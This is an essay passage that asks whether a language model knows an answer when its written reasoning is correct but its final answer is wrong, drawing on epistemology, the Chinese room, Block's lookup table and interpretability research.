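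Another obstacle is too little computation. An experimental model called Huginn can repeat its internal processing before it produces a word. It had to complete a sentence by naming what was too big when someone tried to put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars. After a few repetitions it favoured "jars", but after more it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks".

One mechanism can also interfere with another. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. The network developed a general method, but answers it had memorised earlier still interfered with its results until further training removed them. A habit of answering False that overrode Claude's reasoning would be interference of this kind.

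*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) argues that researchers should at least hold people and models to the same standard. If they ignore people's slips when they assess human grammar, they shouldn't demand near-perfect scores from models, or else they should count the errors of both. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives the example of a base model, one without training in conversation, that can't answer a test about false beliefs in the required format but may still give the right completion a higher probability than the wrong one.

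This defence can protect any claim of competence. A failed test always has some cause, and if a defender may call every cause an obstacle, no result could show that the model lacks the ability. Millière and Rathkopf partly guard against this by counting a demand as auxiliary only if it lowers performance and is conceptually separate from the ability under test. They also treat both success and failure as evidence that later findings can overturn, and say that the most direct way to find the cause of a failure is to look inside the model.

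A dispute about analogies shows how the claim can remain testable. Language models can complete letter patterns about as well as people, but Lewis and Mitchell found that the models did worse when the puzzles used a shuffled alphabet. Webb and colleagues replied that a shuffled alphabet requires counting letter positions, which models do badly without a tool for running code. If they are right, a model with such a tool should solve the puzzles. If it still failed and the defenders kept naming new obstacles, their claim would no longer be testable.

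"Ideal conditions" can include letting a model write out its steps, like a student using scrap paper, because the model still has to do the work. They should not include showing it a completed solution that ends in True, which is closer to giving it the answer.

On Millière and Rathkopf's account, Claude could be fully competent at the logic and still make these errors, because reporting a result is conceptually separate from applying a truth table. But the errors do mean that Claude isn't fully reliable at answering logic questions, which is what a user would care about. Anyone who calls a model competent should therefore specify what it is competent at.

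### The examinee who thinks he is guessing

Philosophers have traditionally held that knowing something requires believing it. *Knowing That P Without Believing That P* (Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel, 2011) retells the best-known challenge to this view, a 1966 example by Colin Radford. Jean is sure that he knows no English history. When someone asks him when Queen Elizabeth died, he says 1603 but feels that he is guessing. He gets many other dates right too, and concludes with surprise that he must know some history. Radford held that Jean had known the date without believing it.

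Keith Lehrer and others replied that Jean didn't know the date because he didn't believe it. David Armstrong thought the case was too unclear to test a theory with. He also suggested that Jean might have two conflicting beliefs, one that Elizabeth died in 1603 and one that she didn't. Radford answered that Jean knew the date because he remembered it.

Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel put a similar story to passers-by on a university campus. In their version, Kate has studied the date many times, panics when the teacher says one minute is left, and writes 1603 as a guess. Of the 30 people asked whether she knew the date, 87% said yes, compared with 37% of another 30 asked whether she believed it. Across five such stories, 77% of answers to the knowledge question and 41% of answers to the belief question were yes.

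Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief*, argue that Kate does believe it. An occurrent belief is a thought that someone consciously endorses at the time, while a dispositional belief is information available to the mind, such as a sleeping person's belief that 7 + 5 = 12. Kate has the date in memory, and her panic only masks it, much as careful packaging stops a fragile glass from breaking. They asked new groups of people about both knowledge and belief, and changed the wording to bring out the dispositional sense:

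| Version of Kate's story | Knew and believed | Knew but did not believe | Did not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 29% | 51% | 20% |
| "Believe" explained as still holding the information | 61% | 20% | 20% |
| Original question, after one about a sleeping student | 47% | 19% | 34% |

The explained wording nearly determines the answer, because it describes belief as information that Kate held even if she couldn't access it. Rose and Schaffer acknowledge the worry that this merely stipulates a new meaning, so they also tried the version with the sleeping student. That version is more convincing because it leaves the question about Kate unchanged, but fewer than half of its participants gave the answer that supports the traditional view. The surveys mainly show that people use "believe" in more than one way.

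Jean gave the right answer but had the wrong opinion of it. Claude's case is almost the reverse, because it reasoned correctly and then gave the wrong answer. A closer human case would be a student who writes the correct answer, 1603, in the margin and then writes 1613 in the blank.

Jean plausibly knows the answers he gave because they came from something he had learned and not from luck. Claude's working passes a similar check. Claude got all seven True or False steps right in each of the 31 outputs, while random guessing would get all seven right only about once in 128 attempts.

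The idea of a mask fits Claude less well, because packaging is outside the glass and panic is temporary. If Claude's lean towards False came from its training, it is a lasting feature of the same network that did the logic. That would be closer to Armstrong's suggestion of two conflicting beliefs.

### Knowing how and knowing that

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is the case. A person can know every rule in a chess manual and still play badly, and a good player may be unable to state the rules of thumb that guide her moves. Ryle argued that skill can't consist in consulting rules before acting, because a rule can be consulted well or badly. Consulting it well would require a further rule, and so on without end.

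Many philosophers reject the separation between knowing how to do something and knowing facts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the usual view is that knowing how to achieve something is knowing that a particular description gives the best way to achieve it. On that view, someone who can recite a game's rules but can't play it doesn't know some of the facts about how to apply them.

Gemma's behavior in the button game looks like Ryle's chess manual example. The model could write that an untried button had an infinite score, but it rarely pressed one. Ryle and his opponents could agree that stating the rule wasn't enough for the model to act on it. Ryle would say it didn't know how to follow the rule, and his opponents could say it lacked a fact about what an infinite score means.

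Claude's errors are different because the working itself showed skill. Claude applied an unfamiliar truth table seven times in a row and wrote down the result. It then failed at the much simpler step of repeating that result as its answer.

Ryle also called "know" a capacity verb, which signifies that a person can get things right, and "believe" a tendency verb. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel quote this passage and build on it to explain Jean and Kate, who can produce the date but have little tendency to rely on it. They point out that someone may likewise know how to juggle six balls and still drop them on most attempts.

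On this account, Claude easily counts as having known the answer, because it solved most problems of the same length and so had the capacity to solve this one. But having the capacity to answer correctly shows little when guessing can also succeed. Nobody juggles six balls by luck, whereas a model that picks between True and False at random will be right half the time. A model should therefore count as able to get the answer right only if it does so more often than it would by guessing.

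### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

On a dispositional account, believing that it will rain is being disposed to take an umbrella, to say so if asked, to feel surprise if the sky clears, and so on. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Schwitzgebel includes dispositions to thought and conscious experience as well as to behaviour. People often have only some of these dispositions. Schwitzgebel calls these in-between cases, in which it is not quite right to say either that the person has the belief or that they lack it.

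Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* applies this to people who sincerely say that all races are intellectually equal but act as if they were not. His survey with Myers-Schulz included a similar story about a professor who says athletes are as able as her other students, has good evidence for it, and still treats them as less intelligent. Of those asked, 63% said she knew they were equally able and 23% said she believed it.

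Claude also shows a mixed pattern. It wrote True at the end of its working but gave False as its final answer. In a new conversation, it read the answer from the same working as True, and when it tried the problems again, only some of its errors recurred. A question like "did it really believe True?" may then have no yes-or-no answer, even for someone who knows everything about the model's behaviour. The comparison with people is imperfect because Schwitzgebel's account also includes conscious experience. If Claude has none, it lacks part of the pattern for every belief, including those it states correctly.

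Other philosophers want a definite answer. Marley-Payne's *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* argues that when speech and action conflict, only one of them can determine what the person believes. Intellectualists choose speech and conscious judgment, so for them the professor believes what she says. Schwitzgebel's *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* argues for judging belief by how a person acts and reacts overall, partly because that is what we ought to care about most.

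The dispute applies fairly well to the button game, where the scores resemble speech and the button press is an action. An intellectualist could say that Gemma believed the untried buttons scored highest, although in the one full output that Schmied and colleagues print, Gemma also wrote that green scored highest. The dispute doesn't apply to the logic problems, because "True" and "False" were both statements. One could treat the final answer as the action, since a user would rely on it, but choosing which statement to call an action would decide the dispute in advance.

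Tamar Gendler describes such conflicts differently. A visitor on a glass walkway above a canyon believes that it is safe but trembles anyway. Gendler calls the state behind the trembling an "alief", an automatic, habitual response that can persist despite what a person believes. In another of the survey's stories, Jamie has just watched a film in which monsters hatch in taps, and she shouts when a friend turns one on. 83% of participants said she knew that only water would come out, and 30% said she believed it. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel concede that some participants may have confused belief with alief.

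One could say that Claude believed True but had an alief, an automatic response, that favored False, which would fit the one-sidedness of its errors. But an alief usually includes a feeling, such as fear, and the logic experiment gives no evidence of one. Without a feeling, "alief" is mostly a new name for a bias. To explain the errors, researchers would have to say what triggers the response and why it affected Claude's answers at depth 7 but rarely at depth 8.

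### Whether language models have beliefs at all

All of this assumes that a language model can have beliefs. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) divide the question into whether models have internal representations of the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act.

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, think the evidence for representations is strong. One of their examples is a model trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without the rules or a picture of the board. Probes could read from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. Changing the internal record of a square also changed the model's next move to fit the altered board. Millière and Buckner add that later research found a collection of local rules in the model, some of them conflicting, and no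 single consistent method for tracking the board.

Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence from action inconclusive about whether language models have beliefs. Coding agents break a goal into parts, test their work and change their plans when something fails. A natural explanation is that the agent has beliefs about the code and is trying to achieve something. But the user sets the goal, each session starts without memories of earlier ones, and training may produce a patchwork of habits instead of a coherent set of aims. Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability potentially the most serious objection, because a small change in a prompt can produce very different behaviour.

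They offer two replies to this objection, but neither fits the logic errors well. The first is that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs, so a model that contradicts itself across conversations is like two people who disagree. But Claude wrote True and False in the same output, so a single agent would have to hold both beliefs. The second is that the model has stable beliefs but sometimes lies about them. But a liar is unlikely to write out seven correct steps to the true answer next to the false one, and nobody in the experiment gave Claude a reason to mislead.

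Goldstein and Levinstein also suggest where a language model would hold the two kinds of belief. Its weights, the numbers fixed by training, would store dispositional beliefs, and the activations produced by a prompt would carry occurrent ones. Unlike Kate, who had the date in her memory before the exam, Claude had no stored answer to a newly made chain of seven operations. Its weights could hold a method for solving the problem, but Claude produced the result only while working through it. If Claude knew the result, it knew it only from then on, and partly by having it written down.

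Herrmann and Levinstein, as summarised by Millière and Buckner, give four conditions for an internal state to count as a belief. The state should track the truth, be consistent with the model's other such states, be readable by the same method across topics, and guide the model's output. Herrmann and Levinstein conclude that existing methods of measurement don't meet these conditions. In one test, probes trained to separate true statements from false ones did worse than chance on the negations of the same statements. The probes had probably learned some surface feature that true sentences tended to share.

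If a probe read True from Claude's activations just before Claude answered False, the state it detected would be true in that instance but would not guide the output, so it would not meet all four conditions.

### Children's gestures, slips and split brains

Psychologists have studied people who are right in one way and wrong in another. From the 1980s on, Susan Goldin-Meadow and colleagues asked children to explain how they solved problems such as 7 + 6 + 5 = __ + 5, and recorded both their words and their gestures. A child might say that she had added up all the numbers while her fingers grouped the 7 and the 6, which add up to the correct answer, 13. Children who often produced such mismatches were more likely to benefit from a lesson than children whose gestures matched their words. In a later experiment, the methods children showed only in gesture also affected how they rated possible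 answers. They rated answers from those methods higher than answers from methods they hadn't shown at all.

Like the child, a model can express a correct idea in one part of its output and leave it out of another. But the child never states the idea in her gestures as plainly as Claude did when it wrote True, and she may be unable to put it into words. Her gestures are more like what a probe finds when a model gives a wrong answer. The studies suggest a test for models. If a mismatch is a sign of partly formed knowledge, a little training should help a model that produces mismatches more than one whose reasoning and answer are both wrong.

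People make slips of action even when they plainly know better. In a diary study from the 1970s, James Reason had 35 volunteers record their slips for two weeks, and they reported more than 400. A typical slip occurs during a familiar routine, when attention is elsewhere and a strong habit takes over. In one of Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel's stories about such a slip, Ben has read that a bridge is closed, but he is enjoying his music and drives past the turning for the detour. Two-thirds of one group said that Ben knew the bridge was closed, and half of another group said that he believed it. With 30 people in each group, the difference could be due to chance.

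Gemma's return to familiar buttons resembles Ben's usual drive to work, since in both cases a habit overrides a correct calculation. Gemma did this after most of its correct calculations, though, which weakens the comparison. If Ben read the notice aloud and then drove to the closed bridge most mornings, his friends would stop calling it a slip. Claude's errors are rarer and less stable, so they fit the comparison better. But Ben's mistake is known to come from divided attention, and researchers have not yet found what causes Claude's.

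Split-brain patients have had surgery, usually for severe epilepsy, that cuts the main connection between the two halves of the brain. A picture shown briefly on the left side of the visual field reaches only the right half, which in most people doesn't control speech. The patient may say he saw nothing while his left hand picks out the matching object. Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux studied a patient whose left hand chose a shovel to go with a snow scene shown only to the right half of his brain. The left half had been shown a chicken's claw, and he explained that the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed.

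The patient's explanation was fluent and sensible but unrelated to the real cause, so it resembles unfaithful reasoning more than correct working followed by a wrong answer. He explained his choice wrongly because information about the snow scene couldn't reach the part of his brain that produces speech. In a language model, every later token can draw on the written "True" through attention, and Claude reported the result correctly in most of its other outputs. If the connection had been cut, Claude would have failed every time. The phrase "computational split-brain syndrome", from *Comprehension Without Competence*, therefore suggests a more complete separation than the evidence supports.

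### What would count as evidence that the model knows

Claude can correct its wrong answers when it rereads its failed outputs, which is some evidence that it knows the right ones. The evidence would be stronger if researchers first deleted the last line of the working, so that Claude had to do the final step itself. If Claude failed with the complete working in front of it, that would be strong evidence that it doesn't know the answer, because the task is so easy. Success doesn't show when Claude came to know the answer, since it may have written "False" before it did the working.

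Researchers could test whether a wrong answer reflects a wrong view of the problem by varying the wording. They could ask whether the value is True, ask whether it is False, or replace the two words with arbitrary symbols. If Claude kept declaring the value False but did well with the symbols, its trouble would be with a word, and it would be reasonable to say that it knew the value. If it chose the wrong value in every wording, the correct last line of its working would look more like an isolated success. If its answer changed from one wording to the next, that would support calling it an in-between case.

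The most telling observation would be whether the model uses the right value later on. After Claude has written True and declared False, researchers could ask it to combine the value of the chain with False, using XOR in one run and TARN in another. XOR is true when exactly one input is true, and TARN when neither is. The pair of replies would then show which value it had used:

| What the model does | Reply with XOR | Reply with TARN |
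|---|---|---|
| Uses the True from its working | True | False |
| Uses the False it declared | False | True |
| Answers False out of habit | False | False |

If the model went on to use the True from its working consistently, its declared answer would be a reporting error, and there would be little reason to deny that it knew the right answer. If it used the False, the wrong answer would have replaced the right one in everything that followed, and the model would no longer know the right answer. It could still have known it earlier, because Garcia found in experiments that a stated answer can override correct working in smaller models.

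## Whether understanding takes more than correct performance

Suppose Claude always used the right value and never got another logic problem wrong. Some philosophers would still deny that it understood the problems, and others would first want to know how it produced its answers. A pupil who copies 68 from an answer key has the right answer without understanding the question. If understanding takes more than right answers, a wrong answer after correct reasoning may also be weaker evidence about understanding than it seems.

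### The Chinese room

In the 1970s, Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one, a man orders a hamburger, gets a badly burnt one and storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate it, but a program with general information about restaurants could answer that he didn't. Some researchers held that a program like this literally understood the story.

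Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, used a thought experiment to argue that a computer could answer questions correctly without understanding them. He imagines himself alone in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read. An English rulebook tells him which symbols to hand out in response to which others, and he identifies them only by their shapes. Without his knowing it, the symbols he receives are stories and questions, and the ones he hands out are answers as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions in English, and to people outside, both sets of answers look equally good, but he understands only the English. Since he has everything a computer gets from the program, he concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding. He doesn't deny that machines can think, because he regards brains as machines.

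The best-known objection, the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and the scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know which symbol meant "hamburger".

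Searle's critics deny that his argument settles the matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a reply by David Cole, who imagines asking the room in Chinese how tall it is or what it had for breakfast. The answers would not describe Searle, and they would reflect beliefs and memories that came from the program. So if anyone in the room understood Chinese, it would be someone other than Searle, and his failure to understand would not show that nobody did. Searle objects that such replies assume that something in the system understands. Cole's reply seems to show that Searle's ignorance of Chinese doesn't rule out understanding in the system, without showing that the system has any.

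A mismatch between reasoning and answer can't help Searle's case, because he already grants the room flawless performance. An observation supports a view only if it is more likely when the view is true than when it is false. The relevant ratio here is

P(mismatch | programs alone can't produce understanding) / P(mismatch | they can)

The argument gives no reason to think this ratio is greater than 1. The man could follow a program that makes mistakes as easily as one that doesn't, and people who understand a question also make slips.

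The man in Searle's Chinese room could write the Chinese symbol for "true" on his scratch paper and then hand out the symbol for "false". In English, he would probably notice the contradiction. He couldn't notice it from the meaning of the Chinese symbols, but the rulebook could include a rule to compare them before he hands one out. A model's failure to notice its own mismatch therefore shows only that it didn't check effectively. A program could include such a check without adding the understanding that Searle thinks is missing.

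If the systems reply is correct, a wrong answer could be an ordinary error by something that understands. It would be a stretch to assign the right reasoning to one mind and the wrong answer to another. Cole argues that one program could create two minds if it answered Chinese and Korean questions with different memories and each speaker denied knowing the other's language. But those speakers would differ in many beliefs, while the model's reasoning and answer disagree only about whether one statement is true.

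### A lookup table that passes for a person

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block also describes a machine that performs perfectly without understanding, but his argument depends on how the machine works. He argues against the idea that intelligence, in the sense of having thought or reason, is just the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says.

Block imagines a team of programmers who record every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party's replies all make sense. When someone types a sentence, a machine finds all the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the person replies, it finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth line from one of them. The machine would reply sensibly to anything for an hour, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because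 the programmers did all the thinking in advance.

One objection to Block's machine is that nobody could build it. Block supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that a definition of intelligence has to cover possible cases as well as practical ones. Someone could add a requirement that an intelligent system avoid such an explosion of possibilities, but this would concede his point, because the requirement concerns what happens inside the machine.

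Block also denies that he is giving "intelligent" a new meaning. Suppose Jones plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once, and we then learn that he is copying each one's moves against the other. We would stop treating his play as evidence of genius, although the moves are the same. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, disputes his use of the lookup table, arguing that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. Even if that is right about a machine with an hour of recorded conversations, the chess example shows that learning how someone produced an answer can change what the answer is evidence of.

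The same point applies when correct reasoning is followed by a wrong answer. Block's programmers could record an output with seven correct logical steps followed by the answer False. It would look exactly like one of Claude's errors, but the steps would have played no part in producing the answer. In another system, the same text could come from a real calculation with a slip at the end, so we can't tell from the transcript alone which process produced it.

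A lookup table would be practical for a narrow test. At depth 7, the logic problems that repeat one operator have eight inputs and nine possible operators, so there are only 9 × 2⁸ = 2,304 of them. A small file could hold every answer, so a perfect score would not prove that a system had worked anything out. Claude presumably had no such file, since the test used invented names, but that is a fact about its training that its score alone can't establish.

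Anyone who calls Claude's error a slip is also making a claim about its internal processes. Block considers the objection that people, unlike his machine, could converse indefinitely if boredom, limited memory and death didn't stop them. He accepts this, but points out that it separates a mechanism for language from other things that interfere with it. Someone who says that Claude could do the logic and merely misreported the result is making a similar separation, and needs evidence that one process got the result and another disrupted the reporting of it.

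None of this requires a model to work like a person. Block grants that Martians with mental mechanisms quite different from ours could be intelligent. His argument rules out some ways of producing an answer but leaves many others open.

### Comprehension built from competences

During the Second World War, Alan Turing wrote instructions in English for human "computers", people who carried out calculations by hand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they didn't need to know what the instructions were for. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this competence without comprehension, and argued in *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017) that evolution and computing both produce highly competent systems that don't understand what they are doing. Termites, for example, build elaborate mounds although no termite has a plan of the mound.

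Dennett holds that comprehension consists of further competences, such as explaining a result, using it somewhere new or spotting a mistake in it. It is not something separate that must be present before competence is possible. A system can therefore have more or less comprehension, and there is no exact point at which real understanding begins.

Searle agrees that understanding comes in degrees but denies that computers have any. He understands stories fully in English, less well in French, even less in German and not at all in Chinese, and he thinks a computer understands stories no better than he understands the Chinese ones. He also warns that if a thermostat has beliefs, as the computer scientist John McCarthy claimed, a theory of belief no longer explains what is special about minds. Someone who shares Dennett's view can reply that having almost no comprehension is still different from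 having a great deal, just as some people are tall although no exact height makes them so.

Block's table is a harder case, because it would have every conversational competence. One possible reason to deny that it understands is that it would be too slow. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dennett considered speed essential to intelligence, since a creature that can't keep up with a changing environment can't look after itself. But the philosopher Tim Maudlin holds that even an extremely slow system could think. Speed seems irrelevant here, because searching the stored replies faster would not make the machine understand them any better.

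On Dennett's view, a model that contradicts its own correct reasoning might have less comprehension than one that doesn't, or it might have comprehension in some respects and lack it in others. Two models could each get 93 out of 100 logic problems right, with the first misapplying the truth table on the other seven and the second applying it correctly every time but misreporting seven results. Anyone could recover all 100 correct answers from the second model's reasoning but only 93 from the first's, so the second model's comprehension is better described as uneven than as less.

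A model that reasons correctly but gives the wrong final answer understands the question somewhat less well than a model that reports all its results correctly, because using a result is one of the abilities that make up understanding. How much less depends on what else the model can do with the result, such as combining it correctly with another value.

### Grasping how things depend on one another

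Philosophers who study knowledge often describe understanding as a grasp of how things fit together. Beckmann and Queloz find versions of this idea in Ludwig Wittgenstein, who wrote of "seeing connections", and Jonathan Kvanvig, who describes grasping the explanatory and conceptual links between pieces of information. Alison Hills and Henk de Regt connect understanding with the ability to handle new situations and to work out what would happen if something were different. Someone might memorise a hundred facts about an engine and still not know what would happen if a valve jammed.

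The logic problems allow a simple test of this ability. TARN is true only when both its inputs are false, so (True TARN False) TARN False comes out True. A researcher could change one input at a time and ask what happens to the result:

| Change | First step | Final value |
|---|---|---|
| None | False | True |
| First input becomes False | True | False |
| Second input becomes True | False | True |
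| Third input becomes True | False | False |

Someone who understands the problem can explain why changing the second input makes no difference. The first input is True, so the first step gives False whatever the second input is. A list of correct final values doesn't include this explanation.

A model that wrote True and then answered False could still pass this test. Its wrong answer would then be weak evidence that it didn't understand TARN. But it would have failed to treat the value of the last step as the answer to the question. If it did this on every problem, we could fairly say that it understood the logic but not what it was supposed to report. Claude usually reported the value correctly, so it probably knew that this value was the answer and sometimes failed to act on that knowledge. Gemma more persistently failed to press the buttons it had scored highest.

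The main difficulty for such accounts is that "grasp" is a metaphor, and the tests for it measure performance. Block's programmers could also have recorded good answers to every what-if question. A real system that succeeds on many cases nobody could have prepared for is unlikely to have memorised the answers, so these tests are good evidence of understanding even if they can't define it. New cases are better evidence than explanations alone, since models with potemkin understanding can explain a concept and then misuse it.

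### Evidence from inside the model

By 2023, researchers disagreed sharply about whether language models understood anything. Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues saw "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4's answers across many subjects. Emily Bender and colleagues had called language models "stochastic parrots" that produce plausible text without understanding it. Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer, who reviewed the disagreement that year, observed that the debate often depends on what people accept as evidence of understanding (cited in Chacón Sartori, 2026, *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*).

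Later research has added evidence about the processes inside models, the kind of evidence Block's argument requires. Beckmann and Queloz draw on this evidence in proposing three tiers of understanding.

The lowest level is conceptual understanding, in which a model connects the different appearances of one thing. Researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that appears when the Golden Gate Bridge is mentioned in several languages, described indirectly or shown in pictures. When they raised the pattern to ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge. The pattern therefore affects what the model writes and doesn't merely accompany mentions of the bridge.

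Understanding the state of the world comes next. Here a model connects such concepts into facts and keeps those facts up to date. The model that tracks an Othello board from a list of moves does this, but not consistently. Towards the end of a game it seems to rely less on its record of the board, possibly because simpler rules of thumb then work well enough.

At the highest tier, principled understanding, a model replaces many separate facts with a procedure that generates them. The example is the network that Nanda and colleagues trained on clock addition, with a clock of 113 hours, so that 55 + 71 = 13. After about 10,000 passes through its training examples, its accuracy on new ones rose from a low level to nearly 100%. By then it was turning each number a into an angle, θₐ = 2πa/113, and combining angles with formulas such as

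cos(θₐ + θ_b) = cos θₐ cos θ_b − sin θₐ sin θ_b

Sums that go past the top of the clock need no extra step, because an angle of more than a full turn lands on the same point as a smaller one. The network thus gave the same answers to its training questions first mainly from memory and later by a general method. This is close to Block's distinction in a real system, although his machine would also match an intelligent person on every new question.

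Beckmann and Queloz hold that this circuit functionally meets the main conditions for explanatory understanding. That seems generous, because an adding machine also has a compact, general mechanism, and Searle uses it as a clear case of something that understands nothing. One difference is that the network learned its method from examples, while engineers designed the machine's. But it isn't obvious why a mechanism's history should determine whether the system understands addition now.

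### A right and a wrong answer from parallel mechanisms

Large models usually run several mechanisms at once for the same task. When a Claude 3.5 model adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates that the sum is around 92, while others compute that its last digit is 5 and that its last two digits are 95. Together they produce 95. Beckmann and Queloz call this a "motley mix", because the mechanisms range from general procedures to memorised text and crude shortcuts.

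A model can answer wrongly even when one of its mechanisms reasons correctly. In work on syllogisms, which are short arguments with two premises and a conclusion, researchers found a circuit that handled the logical form correctly. Other mechanisms responded to whether the content sounded plausible, and they sometimes overrode the circuit. Models were less likely to accept a valid argument that apples are vegetations and vegetations are institutions, so some apples are institutions, than an equally valid one about apples being fruit.

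This could explain how a right and a wrong answer end up side by side. Mechanisms add to the scores of possible next tokens, and the model converts the total scores into probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a mechanism that follows the working adds 3 to the score of True, while a habit adds 4 to the score of False. If nothing else matters, the probability of False is

e⁴ / (e³ + e⁴) ≈ 0.73

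If a different prompt reduces the habit's contribution to 2, the probability of True becomes 0.73, even though the mechanism that follows the working is equally strong in both cases. The habit might be weaker or absent during the earlier steps, so the model could write them all correctly.

A competing mechanism fits Claude's lean towards False and the success of the lookup prompt, but it is too easy to invent one for any error after the fact. Researchers have found competing mechanisms in syllogisms, but apparently nobody has looked for them in Claude's logic errors. The syllogism results also don't transfer directly, because a chain of TARNs has no plausible or implausible content. Researchers could test the idea by disabling a suspected mechanism and checking whether the answer changes to True while the written steps stay correct.

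Some evidence suggests that a model's mechanisms for recall and logical reasoning are separable. Jack Merullo and colleagues removed the parts of a model's weights that mattered for only a few kinds of input. The model became worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but largely kept its ability to reason logically.

If competing mechanisms do cause mismatches, a model can contain a mechanism that deserves to be called understanding and still give the wrong answer, and a right answer doesn't show which mechanism produced it. People rely on shortcuts too, but Beckmann and Queloz argue that people can override them in favour of a few general principles, whereas the mechanisms in a language model seem to have little central control. They conclude that whatever understanding a model has can't justify the trust we place in a person who understands. This seems right for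 a model that answers without writing out its reasoning. Written reasoning gives a model some chance to override a shortcut, though the logic errors show that it can still reason correctly and then give the wrong answer.

### Sound explanations and failed actions

Chacón Sartori argues that understanding also requires a connection between a system's explanations and its actions. The evidence comes mainly from tests of Claude Opus 4.5 on two practical tasks, with GPT-5.2 as a check. In one, the model tried to speed up small programs by adjusting how a compiler translated them into machine instructions. In the other, it adjusted the training settings of a small image-recognition network. In each round, it looked at measurements, explained what was limiting performance, chose a change and saw the result.

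An explanation counted as right if the measurement named in it changed as predicted, and an action counted as successful if it improved performance.

| Task | Successful actions | Right explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up programs | 72% | 41% |
| Tuning a network | 60% | 90% |

The tuning task more closely resembles right reasoning with a wrong answer. If both percentages cover the same attempts, between 30% and 40% of attempts in that task combined a right explanation with an unsuccessful action. In the other task, between 31% and 59% combined a successful action with a wrong explanation. For example, the model proposed to speed up one program by reducing how often the processor failed to find data in its fast memory. The program ran up to 1.3% faster, but the rate of these failures hardly changed.

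Chacón Sartori concludes that the model's actions lack a proper "basing relation" to its explanations. In the philosophy of knowledge, a belief has this relation to reasons when a person holds the belief because of them, rather than just having both. A student who gives the right answer while ignoring the teacher's sound explanation doesn't know the answer on the basis of that explanation. By this standard, understanding requires an explanation that makes sense, matches the facts and guides what the system does.

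The standard is reasonable, but the tuning results don't show that the model fails it. In one round, the model correctly explained that a change of training method had made training unstable by causing sudden jumps in the gradients, which determine how the network's weights change. It then limited the size of the gradients. This was a natural response to the diagnosis, but it failed, and the network's error on held-out data rose from 0.77 to 1.17. A doctor can also choose a treatment because of a correct diagnosis and see it fail. Chacón Sartori notes that a doctor will often know when a disease is beyond her skill, while the model proposes a remedy with the same confidence whether or not the problem is beyond its ability. That is a fault in how the model judges its own abilities, and it doesn't show that the action was unrelated to the explanation.

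The figures for the compiler task are also less stable than they look. In the same paper's test of how many earlier rounds to show the model, the average share of successful actions was 33.3% with five rounds and 20.0% with ten, far below the 72% in the main results. If the share of correct explanations stayed near the 41% in the main results, explanations would have been right more often than actions succeeded, which reverses the original gap. The paper doesn't explain the lower success rates.

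Claude's logic errors are a clearer case of a missing connection, because an answer of False doesn't follow from working that ends in True, even as a bad choice of remedy. But a connection that usually holds can still fail sometimes. In the maze game, for example, gpt-oss-20b's moves tended to follow transplanted reasoning. Editing Claude's working would show whether its answers normally depend on it. If changing the last step from True to False usually changed the answer, the 31 errors would be exceptions to a real connection. If the answer stayed the same, Claude's right answers wouldn't depend on that step any more than its wrong ones do.

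### Understanding and consciousness

Philosophers disagree about whether understanding has anything to do with consciousness. Searle's 1980 argument concerns understanding and, more broadly, intentionality, the property of being about something. By 2010 he was also describing it as an argument that running a program isn't enough for consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the original argument doesn't directly support this change. Someone who separates understanding from consciousness could hold that a program understands language without being conscious, or that a robot is as conscious as a dog without understanding language.

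Block's argument about the lookup table concerns thought and reason, and doesn't depend on whether the machine has experiences. Chacón Sartori explicitly judges explanations and actions by how they function and makes no claim about inner experience. Beckmann and Queloz base their three tiers on how a model organises information. A wrong answer after correct reasoning can count against a model's understanding on some of these accounts, but none of them treats it as evidence about consciousness. A conscious person can make this kind of error by copying down the wrong letter, and so can a calculator that adds correctly but has a faulty display.
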